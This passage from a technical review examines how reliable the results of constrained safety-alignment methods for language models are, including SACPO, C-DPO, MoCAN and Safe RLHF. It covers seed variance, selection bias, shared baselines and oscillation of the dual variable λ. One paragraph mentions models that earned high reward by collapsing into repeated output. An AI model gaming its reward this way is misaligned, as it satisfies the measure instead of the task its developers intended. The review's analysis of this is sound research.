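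The ranking of algorithms also changed with the task. When a 2-billion-parameter model scored the outputs, IPO beat the starting model in 66% of comparisons on summaries but in only 48% on helpfulness and harmlessness. DPO beat it in 62% and 67%, respectively. With 200 prompts per comparison, each figure has a standard error of about 3.5 points. IPO's 18-point drop between tasks is too large for the choice of prompts to explain, but its four-point lead over DPO on summaries could easily be due to that choice.

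The paper mentions no repeats with new seeds among its 3,500 runs. The grid it describes accounts for only about 1,400 of those runs, and the list of best settings includes a learning rate outside that grid, so the sweep was probably wider than described.

The SACPO experiments illustrate how much tuning a new dataset or starting model can require in constrained alignment. The table lists the learning rate and the number of epochs for each stage. HH-RLHF is a public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness preferences from Anthropic, and Pythia is an open model with a different architecture.

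| Starting model and data | Helpfulness stage | Safety stage |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.00002, 3 epochs | 0.00002, 3 epochs |
| Llama-2-7B, HH-RLHF | 0.000005, 2 epochs | 0.000005, 2 epochs |
| Pythia-6.9B, PKU-SafeRLHF-30K | 0.000001, 2 epochs | 0.000005, 1 epoch |

The learning rate for helpfulness differs by a factor of 20 between the first row and the last. Adjusting it is normal practice, but Wachi and colleagues don't explain how they chose these values or how many others they tried. SACPO improved both helpfulness and harmlessness in all three cases. This is evidence that the method works on several models once tuned, but weaker evidence of what a team would get by applying the first row's settings to a new model.

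### Does the order of training matter in SACPO?

SACPO's two stages each have a penalty of their own. Writing $\beta_h$ for the penalty in the helpfulness stage and $\beta_s$ for the one in the safety stage, the ideal result is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta_h}\right) \exp\!\left(-\frac{c(x,y)}{\beta_s}\right)$$

Each stage multiplies the probabilities by one of the two exponential factors, so the order of the stages should not matter. The table gives the measured win rates against the starting model, with helpfulness first in each cell and harmlessness second.

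| Order of training | Second-stage penalty 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO for helpfulness, then DPO for safety | 0.627 / 0.793 | 0.685 / 0.805 | 0.722 / 0.697 | 0.731 / 0.572 |
| KTO for helpfulness, then DPO for safety | 0.595 / 0.856 | 0.725 / 0.789 | 0.681 / 0.730 | 0.734 / 0.676 |
| DPO for helpfulness, then KTO for safety | 0.498 / 0.454 | 0.479 / 0.491 | 0.556 / 0.530 | 0.660 / 0.524 |
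| DPO for safety, then DPO for helpfulness | 0.428 / 0.696 | 0.638 / 0.761 | 0.672 / 0.738 | 0.672 / 0.807 |

The first and last rows look very different, and Wachi and colleagues single out the setting of 0.01, where the helpfulness win rates are 0.627 and 0.428. The two models at that setting had different targets, because the runs that began with helpfulness used $\beta_h = 0.1$, while the run that began with safety used $\beta_h = 0.01$ in its second stage. The theory therefore does not predict that the two models will match.

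Only one pair of DPO models matches on the penalties for both scores, $\beta_h = 0.1$ and $\beta_s = 0.01$. They are the first model in the top row and the last model in the bottom row. (The paper labels the latter $\beta_h = 0.05$, the same as its neighbour, but the list of settings implies 0.1.) Their helpfulness win rates are 0.627 and 0.672, and their harmlessness win rates are 0.793 and 0.807. If the prompts were separate samples, each difference would have a standard error of about 0.06, so the one fair comparison shows no clear effect of order.

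The bottom row does conflict with the theory in another way. A weaker penalty in the helpfulness stage should produce a more helpful model, but the opposite happened. The model had a helpfulness win rate of 0.605 after safety training alone, and training it for helpfulness at a penalty of 0.01 lowered this to 0.428. The drop is nearly three standard errors, so the choice of prompts is an unlikely cause. The cause could be one bad training run or a repeatable effect of the weak penalty, perhaps with probability moving to responses outside the data, as in the toy experiment.

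Smaller irregularities are even harder to interpret. In the second row, harmlessness falls steadily as the penalty rises, as the theory predicts. Helpfulness should rise if the two goals conflict, but it goes 0.595, 0.725, 0.681, 0.734. The dip of 0.044 is about four times the larger of the two printed standard deviations, but those measure only GPT-4's consistency. The choice of 129 prompts alone gives each win rate a standard error of about 0.04. One training run per cell is also not enough to separate an effect of the setting from random variation between runs.

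### Rankings that change with model size

Li found that the ranking of training methods reversed between models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems solved under strict scoring, which requires the answer in a set format.

| Method | 3B, all weights | 3B, LoRA | 7B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.69 | 10.69 | 75.82 |
| SFT | 18.35 | 18.04 | 76.42 |
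| DPO | 14.44 | 16.00 | 83.85 |
| SimPO | 6.90 | 6.90 | 85.82 |

SimPO went from worst to best, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) from best to worst. Because the 7B runs used LoRA, Li also trained 3B models with LoRA and got the same ranking as without it. This makes model size a more likely cause of the reversal than LoRA, though Li could not test a 7B model without LoRA.

Much of the reversal seems to come from formatting. Lenient scoring, which looks for the right answer anywhere in the response, would lower SimPO's 7B score by 4.9 points to about 80.9% and raise SFT's by 3.9 points to about 80.3%. The gap between them would shrink from 9.4 points to 0.6. The 7B results also appear to come from one distinct run per method, and seed variation could produce SimPO's two-point lead over DPO.

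The fixed hyperparameters complicate the comparison further. Li used β = 0.1 and the same learning rate for both methods at every model size. SimPO divides the log-probability of a response by its length and DPO doesn't, so the same β has a different effect in each. Li defends using untuned default settings as closer to what most practitioners do, which is reasonable. But the ranking then applies only to these settings, which may suit SimPO better at some model sizes than at others.

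Li reports another reversal on MATH, a harder set of competition problems, where SimPO rose from last place to second among five methods. The five scores span only 0.54 points, less than the standard error of a single score, which is about 0.6 points with 5,000 problems. The ranking therefore carries almost no information.

These results are a reason to be cautious about evidence from 7-billion-parameter models in constrained alignment, where all four of the main DPO methods used models of that size. Nobody has compared the methods on a larger model, so it is unknown whether SACPO or MoCAN would rank differently there.

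### What picking the best setting does to a result

Tuning creates a bias of its own. Suppose a team trains one model at each of $n$ settings that are in truth equally good, and reports the highest score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the expected value of the highest is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } n] = \mu + k_n \sqrt{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{eval}}^2}$$

where μ is the true average, $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the between-run standard deviation and $\sigma_{\text{eval}}$ is the standard deviation of the evaluation noise. The factor $k_n$ is 0.56 for two settings, 1.03 for four, 1.42 for eight and about 2.0 for 27. With a combined standard deviation of two points, the best of four equal settings looks two points better than average, and the best of 27 looks four points better.

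The bias is smaller if one setting is much better than the others, because that setting will usually score highest without luck. It is also smaller if the settings share prompts that raise or lower all their scores equally.

Testing the winner again on new prompts is good practice, but it removes only the bias that comes from evaluation noise. The rest comes from the training run. The winning model really is better than average and will stay better on any test, but another team that trains with the same setting should expect an average model.

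Choosing runs by reward also risks selecting a model that merely exploits the reward. Spangher and colleagues saw some models earn high rewards after collapsing into identical repeated output. They picked the best runs using both reward and ROUGE, a measure of overlap with a reference text, and then compared those runs' responses with the starting model's. Using a second measure makes it less likely that the selected model merely exploits the reward.

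### Choosing λ and drawing trade-off curves

A search for λ is also a selection among settings, and it can select a value at which most runs exceed the cost limit. Suppose a team trains one model at each of four nearby values of λ, and the average cost over all possible runs is 0.3 above the limit at each value. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.5 (an invented figure) and we ignore evaluation noise, a single run meets the limit 27% of the time, but at least one of the four does so 72% of the time. The team would probably find a model that truly meets the limit and report its λ, but anyone who retrained at that λ would miss the limit 73% of the time.

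C-DPO's 15-round search had this structure, and its separate final test could confirm the chosen model but not the choice of λ. A team that wants to recommend a λ to others needs to retrain at the chosen value with new seeds.

Many papers plot a trade-off curve of helpfulness against safety for several values of λ rather than name a single winner. The curve is more informative than one point. Huang and colleagues trained MoCAN at eight values, and larger values tended to give more safety and less helpfulness. A trend across eight separately trained models is unlikely to result from chance in one run.

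Luck has more influence on whether one method's curve lies outside another's. Readers look at the outermost points, and those are the models that were lucky on at least one score. A method with more points on the plot has more chances to look good. If eight new models and one baseline were all equally good, with independent noise in both scores, the chance that at least one of the eight would beat the baseline on both is about 69%. In a real sweep the models differ, since λ spreads them along the curve, so the 69% only illustrates the problem. Comparing curves with equal numbers of settings helps, as does comparing whole curves instead of their best points.

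### One released model as everybody's baseline

C-DPO, SACPO and MoCAN all use Beaver-v1, a single model trained with Safe RLHF, as a baseline. Repeating the comparison in more papers does not show how much the results of Safe RLHF training vary.

SACPO's results show how much can depend on that one model, Beaver-v1, which has win rates of 0.596 for helpfulness and 0.692 for harmlessness. Of the 19 SACPO models that were trained in two stages or made by averaging a two-stage model with the helpful one, nine beat it on both measures. So does a model that Wachi and colleagues trained only for safety. If a typical Safe RLHF run scored 0.05 higher on each measure (again an invented figure), only four of the nine would beat it. Four would still be a good result for SACPO, but the number of wins is weak evidence of how secure the lead is.

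There is still a good argument for using the released model. Safe RLHF uses reinforcement learning and adjusts λ during training, and Huang and colleagues describe such methods as unstable and sensitive to hyperparameters. A team that retrained it to compare with their own method might choose poor settings, and the weak baseline would make their method look better. The released checkpoint was at least tuned by people who wanted Safe RLHF to succeed.

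The released checkpoint, Beaver-v1, could be harder to beat than a typical run. If the Safe RLHF team trained several models and released the best, the baseline has benefited from selection too, and later comparisons understate the advantage of the newer methods. If they trained only one, it may be better or worse than a typical run. Retraining Safe RLHF several times with its original code and settings would show where Beaver-v1 falls in the range, and including Beaver-v1 in the comparison would show whether the retrained models were badly tuned.

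## Why does the dual variable make results unstable?

Methods that adjust the dual variable λ during training rely on cost estimates that are noisy and often out of date. Near the cost limit, a small error in λ can also change the cost a lot. As a result, λ can swing around the right value, and whether the final model meets the limit depends partly on when training stops. Reinforcement-learning researchers have measured such swings. In language model alignment, most papers cite this instability as a reason for a new method without measuring it.

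### One update of λ

A round of training has three steps. The program first trains the model for the current λ, either to the end or for a few steps. It then samples responses from the model and averages their costs, which gives an estimate $\hat{c}_t$ for round $t$. Last, it changes λ:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_t + \eta\,(\hat{c}_t - C)\big)$$

Here $C$ is the cost limit and $\eta$ is the step size. If the cost is above the limit, λ, the penalty on harm, rises and the next round puts more weight on safety; if it is below, λ falls and the model can regain some helpfulness. The maximum with zero keeps λ from going negative, which would reward the model for causing harm. Huang and colleagues point out that C-DPO's update omits this maximum, though the omission probably made no difference in the published search, where λ levelled off near 0.4.

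C-DPO trains a model with DPO for each new λ. Safe RLHF and the adaptive version of primal-dual DPO instead keep training one model while λ changes, so the objective keeps changing before the model has fully adapted to it.

### Overshoot in a small example

In *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) use an example with one prompt and two possible responses. The risky response has a reward of 1 and a cost of 0.7, and the cautious one has a reward of 0 and a cost of −0.3. With average cost limited to 0, the model may give the risky response at most 30% of the time. The reference model already gives it 30% of the time, and β is 0.05. The right value of λ is 1, because both responses then have the same net score and the reference model is optimal.

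Li and colleagues updated the model and λ together in gradient steps of size 0.6, and training never settled. The table uses their step size for λ, but for an idealized case in which each round trains the model perfectly for the current λ and measures its cost without error.

| Round | λ | Share of risky responses | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 100% | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 100% | 0.70 |
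| 3 | 0.84 | 91% | 0.61 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1% | −0.29 |
| 5 | 1.03 | 18% | −0.12 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 47% | 0.17 |
| 7 | 1.07 | 10% | −0.20 |
| 8 | 0.95 | 55% | 0.25 |

More rounds don't help, because λ ends up alternating between about 0.95 and 1.09, and the model alternates between giving the risky response 54% of the time and 6% of the time.

The average over rounds looks much better than the individual models. Adding up the updates over $T$ rounds in which λ stays positive gives

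$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\,(\hat{c}_t - C) = \frac{\lambda_{\text{end}} - \lambda_{\text{start}}}{\eta\, T}$$

If λ stays within a fixed range, the right side shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows, however much the individual rounds swing. In rounds 4 to 8 of the table, the average cost is −0.04, which meets the limit, but the final model, from round 8, exceeds it by 0.25.

This is why many theoretical guarantees cover only the average of the rounds (the "average iterate"), not the last one. To use such a guarantee, a company would have to keep all five models and pick one at random for each prompt. Du and colleagues' guarantee covers a single model drawn at random from all rounds, but two of the five models here exceed the limit, so the drawn model may exceed it too. Their bound also contains a term that shrinks only with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving that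 term takes four times as many rounds. C-DPO avoids this problem by keeping the best model that met the limit in any round, but choosing the best one introduces selection bias.

### Delay and noise

Overshoot can also happen with a small step size if the model responds slowly. Suppose a fully trained model's cost falls by 10 for each unit increase in λ, λ starts 0.1 too low, and η is 0.05. If each round trains the model fully, its cost exceeds the limit by 1.0, then 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, with no overshoot.

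Now suppose that each round moves the cost only a fifth of the way to the value it would eventually reach under the current λ. The cost goes 1.0, 0.9, 0.73. After the third round λ is above its right value, but the model is still well over the limit, so λ keeps rising. By the tenth round the cost has fallen to 0.33 below the limit, and the model is more cautious than it needs to be. Stopping after three rounds would produce an unsafe model even though the search was working as designed.

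Noise keeps λ moving even after it has reached the right value. If the cost falls by $k$ per unit of λ, training is otherwise perfect, and each cost estimate has an independent error with standard deviation $s$, the model's true cost will vary from round to round with a standard deviation of

$$s\,\sqrt{\frac{\eta k}{2 - \eta k}}$$

In each round, C-DPO estimated cost from 4,000 responses, four for each of 1,000 prompts. Individual costs had a standard deviation of 16.70, so $s$ would be between 0.26 and 0.53, depending on how similar the responses to the same prompt are. At $\eta k = 0.5$, the true cost would then vary by 0.15 to 0.30. This variation is not negligible, because the C-DPO model at λ = 0.4 was 0.58 below its limit. If the search used the same prompts in every round, the part of the error that comes from the choice of prompts would stay constant, and it would shift λ instead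 of making it jump.

Averaging over more rounds reduces noise but adds delay. The adaptive version of primal-dual DPO uses the average cost of the last 128 responses. At the stated batch size of 16, those responses span eight training steps, and the whole run has only 20.

The theoretical version of the same method estimates cost in a noisier way. People label each response as safe or unsafe several times, and a formula turns the share of "unsafe" labels into a cost. If all the labels agree, the formula gives an infinite value, so a program would have to cap it. If the true cost were −3, all ten labels in a set of ten would agree about 60% of the time. Du and colleagues avoided the problem in their experiments by using a published cost model.

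### How sensitive cost is to λ

For the ideal model $\pi_\lambda$, the sensitivity has an exact formula. The model's log-probability for a response is

$$\log \pi_\lambda(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z_\lambda(x)$$

Raising λ slightly lowers the middle term by $c/\beta$ per unit. It also changes the normaliser, whose logarithm falls by the average cost for that prompt divided by β. Together,

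$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \lambda} \log \pi_\lambda(y \mid x) = -\frac{c(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[c \mid x]}{\beta}$$

Responses that cost more than the prompt's average become less likely, and cheaper ones become more likely. Multiplying by the cost and averaging over the model's responses turns the right side into a variance, and averaging over prompts then gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[c] = -\frac{1}{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\lambda}(c \mid x)\big]$$

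Huang and colleagues derive the same quantity as the curvature of the function that their method minimises to find λ. Only the variance in cost among responses to the same prompt counts. If some prompts always lead to costly responses and others never do, changing λ does not change how often costly responses occur.

With β = 0.1 and a within-prompt variance of 1, the cost falls by 10 per unit of λ, so an error of 0.05 in λ changes the cost by about 0.5. In the example with two responses, the variance is 0.21 and β is 0.05, so the formula gives a cost increase of 0.21 when λ is lowered from 1 to 0.95. The exact increase is 0.24, and the share of risky responses rises from 30% to 54%.

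The formula also explains why the updates in the table never settled. Near the right value, each round multiplies the error in λ by $1 - \eta V/\beta$, where $V$ is the within-prompt variance. If $\eta V/\beta$ is above 1, λ overshoots, and if it is above 2, the overshoot grows with each round. In the example it is 2.52. The step size η therefore needs to be smaller when β is smaller or the responses are more varied, so a step size that worked in one experiment may fail in another.

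λ can be estimated accurately even when sensitivity is high, because a steep curve crosses the limit at a well-defined point. With a slope of 10, misjudging the cost by 0.1 puts λ off by only 0.01, and the resulting model misses the limit by the original 0.1. High sensitivity is a problem when errors in λ have another cause, such as delay or copying a value from an experiment with different data.

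### When the formula fails for trained networks

C-DPO's published results allow a rough comparison with the formula. Liu and colleagues report an average cost of 12.45 for plain DPO, which ignores cost and so stands in for λ = 0. The average was −0.58 at λ = 0.4 and −9.47 at λ = 1. The cost fell by about 33 per unit of λ between the first two settings and by about 15 between the last two. At those rates, an error of 0.05 in λ would move the cost by 0.7 to 1.6, which is more than the 0.58 by which the λ = 0.4 model met the limit. Each setting has only one model, so part of these differences could be chance.

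The formula gives a very different slope when we use the trained model's own variance. The variance of all the model's costs is about 279. If two thirds of that is within prompts, the formula predicts a slope of about 1,900, so an error of 0.05 would move the cost by more than 90.

The formula fails here because DPO training on 15,000 pairs leaves the model far from the ideal one. At β = 0.1, a gap of ten points in net score multiplies the ideal model's odds between two responses by $e^{100}$. The ideal model would give nearly all its probability to one response per prompt, so its within-prompt variance would be close to zero.

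The way C-DPO labels pairs also makes results unstable. It compares the two responses' net scores directly, so changing λ affects training only when it changes which response wins. In the invented pair used earlier to explain relabelling, the preferred response changes at λ = 3/7, or about 0.43, so moving λ from 0.5 to 1 does not change that pair's label. How sensitive the cost is to λ therefore depends on how many pairs change labels near the current value.

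MoCAN, which draws labels at random as the theory requires, came much closer to its prediction. Huang and colleagues predicted that the reduction in cost would grow by 2.27 between λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.9. Going by the midpoints of their confidence intervals, it grew by 2.30, with an uncertainty of roughly 0.4 from the test results. Two points on a curve are limited evidence, but they suggest that the theory can describe a real 7-billion-parameter model quite well.

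Even then, the formula applies only to small changes in λ, because the variance changes as the model becomes safer. It also assumes that the model has finished adapting to the current λ. If it hasn't, its cost depends on the path λ took, so two runs that reach the same λ by different routes can have different costs.

### Measured and asserted instability

Nobody appears to have published λ paths over several seeds for a constrained language model. Liu and colleagues describe reinforcement-learning methods as expensive and often unstable, and Huang and colleagues cite earlier research that found methods that keep updating λ to be unstable. Wachi and colleagues say that noisy evaluation of language models makes λ hard to optimise, and that the nature of language makes this noise inevitable. Pandit and colleagues list training instability as one of three limitations of Safe RLHF that motivate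 their method. These claims are plausible, but they are reasons for trying a new method rather than measurements of instability.

The better evidence comes from reinforcement learning outside language models. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared agents trained with many fixed values of λ to agents whose λ updated automatically. Reward and cost were highly sensitive to λ, and the automatic updates oscillated during training. Even so, the agents with automatic updates matched and sometimes beat those with the best fixed λ, so oscillation during training does not necessarily mean a bad final result.

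Li and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to a direct measurement in language model alignment. They trained Alpaca-7B with standard updates and with their own, and the standard version ended up less safe. However, they deliberately chose large step sizes to make the standard training unstable, 0.00005 for the model and 0.5 for λ. These are about five and 12 times the values that Du and colleagues list for Beaver-v3, a released Safe RLHF model (0.00000965 and 0.04). The experiment shows that the standard updates can fail on a real language model when the steps are large, but not that they fail at ordinary settings. Li and colleagues mention no repeated runs in their main text.

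Du and colleagues plot one path of λ for their adaptive version. As it should, λ rises while the model exceeds the limit and falls once the model meets it. The plot covers twenty training steps, which is too few to tell whether λ would have oscillated later.

Their results for different cost limits are more worrying. The table converts their harmlessness scores to costs.

| Cost limit in training | Test cost | Test reward |
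|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | −2.47 | −12.34 |
| 1.495 | 3.05 | −9.96 |
| 1.5 | 4.54 | −4.26 |
| 1.6 | 5.63 | 1.66 |

Raising the limit by 0.005, from 1.495 to 1.5, raised the test cost by 1.49 and the reward by 5.71. In theory, the cost of the ideal model rises by no more than the limit does. Training and testing used different cost models, so their scales may differ, but a factor of 300 is very unlikely. Either unstable λ updates or ordinary variation between runs could explain the jump. Repeating the runs in the two middle rows with a few seeds would show which explanation is right.

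The table is also hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. On the same test prompts, with the same two scoring models, the version with λ fixed at 3 had a cost of −10.60 and a reward of 0.14. Both are better than the adaptive version's scores at its standard limit of 1.495, although Du and colleagues report that the adaptive version performs better. One of the tables may be mislabelled, so the size of the jump is somewhat uncertain.

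### Damping the updates

An engineer would recognise the λ update as a simple controller, like a thermostat that adjusts the heating according to how long a room has been too cold. The standard update is pure "integral" control: λ depends on the accumulated violations of the past. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, add two terms. Leaving out some details of how their method truncates the terms at zero,

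$$\lambda_t = \max\Big(0,\; K_I \sum_{i \le t} e_i + K_P\, e_t + K_D\,(e_t - e_{t-1})\Big), \qquad e_t = \hat{c}_t - C$$

The proportional term, with weight $K_P$, responds to the current violation and disappears when the violation does. The derivative term, with weight $K_D$, responds to whether the cost is rising or falling. Stooke and colleagues found that PID control led to less oscillation and fewer violations on simulated robot tasks. The 2025 study also found less oscillation, but PID control needed careful tuning to do better consistently across tasks. Neither study tested it on language models.

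The optimistic method of Li and colleagues comes from a different branch of mathematics but does something very similar. In their 7B experiment, it replaces the latest violation $e_t$ in the update with $2e_t - e_{t-1}$, a guess at the next one that assumes the trend will continue. Summing these updates gives

$$\lambda_{T+1} = \lambda_1 + \eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t + \eta\,(e_T - e_0)$$

This is integral control plus a proportional term whose weight equals the step size. The experiment applies the update to log λ, so there the match holds for log λ. The next table shows cost relative to the limit for the slow-responding model from the delay example.

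| Update | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 7 | Round 9 | Round 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.30 | −0.08 | −0.29 | −0.33 |
| Optimistic | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.06 | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Proportional term with weight 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.11 | −0.04 | −0.09 | −0.08 |

Both changes reduce the overshoot, and the larger proportional term reduces it more. But the proportional term also passes noise from the cost estimate into λ. An error of 0.26 in the estimate moves λ by 0.013 through the standard update and by a further 0.026 through the proportional term. Damping therefore helps most when delay is the main problem and cost estimates are accurate.

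Li and colleagues prove that their method brings the last model, not just the average, steadily closer to the ideal one. For real networks, they prove only that the last model ends up in a neighbourhood of the ideal. The size of this neighbourhood is the error in each update times a factor that can reach $2/(1-\rho)$, where ρ is the fraction of the distance to the ideal that remains after each round. At ρ = 0.99 that factor can reach 200, so even small errors could leave the guarantee very loose.

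The 7B experiment also doesn't match the theorem closely. The theorem covers a method that looks ahead when updating both the model and λ, while the experiment seems to look ahead only for λ and trains the model with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

### Solving for λ before training

MoCAN removes the feedback loop. Huang and colleagues sampled 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from the starting model and scored them once. For any λ, the formula for $\pi_\lambda$ gives each response's weight, which lets them predict the trained model's cost without training it. They find the right λ by minimising a smooth convex function of one variable, which takes little computing. The model then needs only one DPO run.

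λ also depended on the amount of data. For reasonably large safety margins, it settled once there were about 600 prompts. With fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, however, it was too high, especially when the constraint was strict.

The bias arises because the prediction can only reweight the responses already sampled. With one response per prompt, that response gets all the weight at any λ, so the predicted cost never falls and the search raises λ without end. With ten, the prediction can shift weight to the safest of them, but the real model could produce a safer one. The method therefore underestimates how much a given λ lowers the cost and chooses a λ higher than necessary. This error favors safety but reduces helpfulness, and adding more prompts doesn't fix it.

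λ can't oscillate in this method because nothing updates it after training begins. In return, nothing corrects it either. If DPO stops short of the ideal model, or a particular run comes out more harmful than usual, λ stays where it was. Li and colleagues make a related objection, that the method relies on an ideal model that a real network may not be able to represent. The close match between predicted and measured safety suggests that this was not a serious problem in MoCAN's own experiments.

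A λ chosen in advance also makes seed variation easier to study. If several runs use the same λ, differences in their costs can't come from differences in λ.

### Fixing λ by hand

SACPO and the main version of primal-dual DPO treat λ as a setting the researcher chooses. This also avoids oscillation, but nothing in the training enforces the limit, so the researcher has to train at several values of λ and check which models meet the limit.

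In SACPO, the penalty in the second stage equals β/λ. For the models trained with DPO for helpfulness and then for safety, β was 0.1, so the four settings correspond to λ = 1, 2, 4 and 10. The harmlessness win rates given earlier rise up to λ = 4 and then level off. A large error in λ therefore seems to make little difference to safety above 4, but a great deal between 1 and 4. A researcher who wants repeatable safety could choose a λ in the range where the win rate is flat and accept some loss of helpfulness.

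The theory offers little reassurance about a badly chosen value. The bound that Wachi and colleagues prove on violations of the limit contains the factor

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{2B\,|\lambda^\star - \hat{\lambda}|}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\lambda^\star$ is the right value, $\hat{\lambda}$ is the chosen one and $B$ limits the size of the scores. With β = 0.1 and $B = 1$, an error of 0.05 multiplies the bound by 2.7, and an error of 0.5 multiplies it by about 22,000. Actual violations may be far smaller, but the bound can't rule out large ones.

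P-SACPO searches for λ without training more models. It takes the helpful model, which corresponds to λ = 0, and a very cautious one trained at λ = 10, and averages their weights with a share $q$ for the cautious model. If it averaged the two models' log-probabilities instead, the ideal result would be exactly the model for λ = 10$q$, because

$$(1-q)\,r + q\,(r - 10c) = r - 10q\,c$$

Averaging weights only approximates this, and no one yet knows how closely. But testing another $q$ takes no training, so a team can evaluate each mixture thoroughly.

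The final model's cost can change even when λ is fixed. Du and colleagues kept λ at 3 and trained the first-stage helpfulness model on less and less of its data. The final model's cost fell from −10.60 with all the data to −12.12 with 1% of it, and its reward fell from 0.14 to −0.69. All the models' costs were far below zero, but a shift of 1.5 would matter for a model close to its limit.

A well-damped adaptive method might give costs that vary less between seeds than a fixed λ does, even though its λ varies more. If one run happens to produce a more harmful model, its measured cost is higher, so λ rises and later training brings the cost back down. A fixed λ does not respond, so the difference carries through to the final model. Testing this would require running both methods with several seeds and reporting the final costs alongside the final values of λ.

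### Penalising only violations

CS-RLHF, the method of Pandit and colleagues, keeps a fixed λ but applies it only when the model exceeds the limit:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda \max\big(0,\; \mathbb{E}[c] - C\big)$$

The method adds the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. With an ordinary fixed λ, the model keeps giving up reward to lower its cost even when it is already safe enough. With this method, it stops doing so once its cost is down to the limit.

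They prove that the best solution exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$, where rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$. They argue that the penalty for exceeding the limit by more than ε would then outweigh any possible gain in reward. But that gain can be as large as $2R_{\max}$, so the safe threshold is $2R_{\max}/\epsilon$. For rewards between −10 and 10 and a tolerance of 0.1, λ would have to be at least 200.

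In practice, the method uses a moderate λ. This can be enough because, in theory, any λ above the right value for the original problem puts the ideal model exactly on the limit, while any λ below that value leaves the model over the limit. The method therefore needs only an upper bound on the right value, which is easier to find than the value itself.

However, noise also affects when the penalty applies. The program switches the penalty on or off according to an estimated cost, and near the limit the estimate will often be on the wrong side. Suppose the right λ is 0.4 and the estimate has a normally distributed error with standard deviation $s$. With small training steps and a penalty of 4, training settles where the penalty is on 10% of the time and the cost is 1.28$s$ below the limit. With a penalty of 0.5, it settles where the penalty is on 80% of the time and the cost is 0.84$s$ above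 the limit. A large λ therefore creates a safety margin, but its size depends on the noise in the estimates rather than on a deliberate choice about safety.

The experiments can't show how much the penalty helps, because CS-RLHF also replaced the cost model. Its harmlessness win rate with human evaluators was 0.595 against Safe RLHF, but only 0.519 against SACPO and 0.513 against P-SACPO, which also avoid updating λ during training. The result against SACPO comes from 554 wins and 509 losses, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in six. Against P-SACPO, 948 of the 1,172 comparisons were ties. To test the penalty, a team would need to train the new cost model's policy once with the rectified penalty and once with ordinary λ updates, and repeat each with several seeds.

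## What has reinforcement-learning research learned about reporting variance?

Reinforcement-learning researchers have found that three to five training runs are often too few to show which of two methods is better. Their evidence comes mostly from video games and simulated robots, where an agent learns by trial and error and a team can sometimes complete hundreds of runs. The number of runs needed depends on the claim, and some of the field's statistical tools give misleading results if applied unchanged to language models.

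### Identical methods that looked different

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in each group. The two average curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test comparing them gave a p-value of 0.0016.

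Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and a test at the usual 5% level would find a significant difference in around six of them even if there were no real difference between the groups. A single such split therefore proves that five-run averages can mislead, but it doesn't show how often they do.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, measured how often statistical tests raise a false alarm by finding a significant difference between runs of the same algorithm. In their first example, they compared two sets of five runs of one algorithm on the same robot task. A t-test gave a p-value of 0.031, and a 95% bootstrap interval for the difference ran from 259 to 1,564 points, so both methods raised a false alarm. They then repeatedly drew two random groups from 42 runs of one algorithm and tested for a difference. With five runs per group, the bootstrap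 test raised a false alarm about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The rate for Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, was only slightly above 5%.

The bootstrap does badly with few runs because it can only reuse the scores it has. With three runs, the usual 95% bootstrap interval for the mean extends from the lowest score to the highest. If scores vary symmetrically around the true mean, all three fall on the same side of it a quarter of the time, so the interval contains the true mean only 75% of the time.

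Using few runs also makes it easy to miss real differences. In another example, Colas and colleagues compared two variants of an algorithm whose average scores over five runs were 3,523 and 4,905. They calculated that if the true difference were as large as the measured one, a test with five runs per variant would miss it 51% of the time, and one with ten runs per variant would miss it 19% of the time. These figures are for a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. The more common two-sided test would miss the difference about 65% of the time with five runs and 30% with ten.

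Such calculations need an estimate of the standard deviation between runs, and estimates from small pilot studies are unreliable. In one of their examples, the experiment needed 17 runs, but if five pilot runs had by chance given a low estimate, the calculation would have produced seven. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs, which is more than most teams plan for the whole experiment.

Henderson and colleagues also found problems that extra seeds would not fix. They ran three published implementations of one algorithm with nominally the same settings, and the average scores on the running task were 1,939, 834 and 205. They criticised papers that average only their best few runs. If scores follow a bell curve, averaging the best five of ten runs raises the result by about 0.74 standard deviations.

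### Better summaries of a few runs

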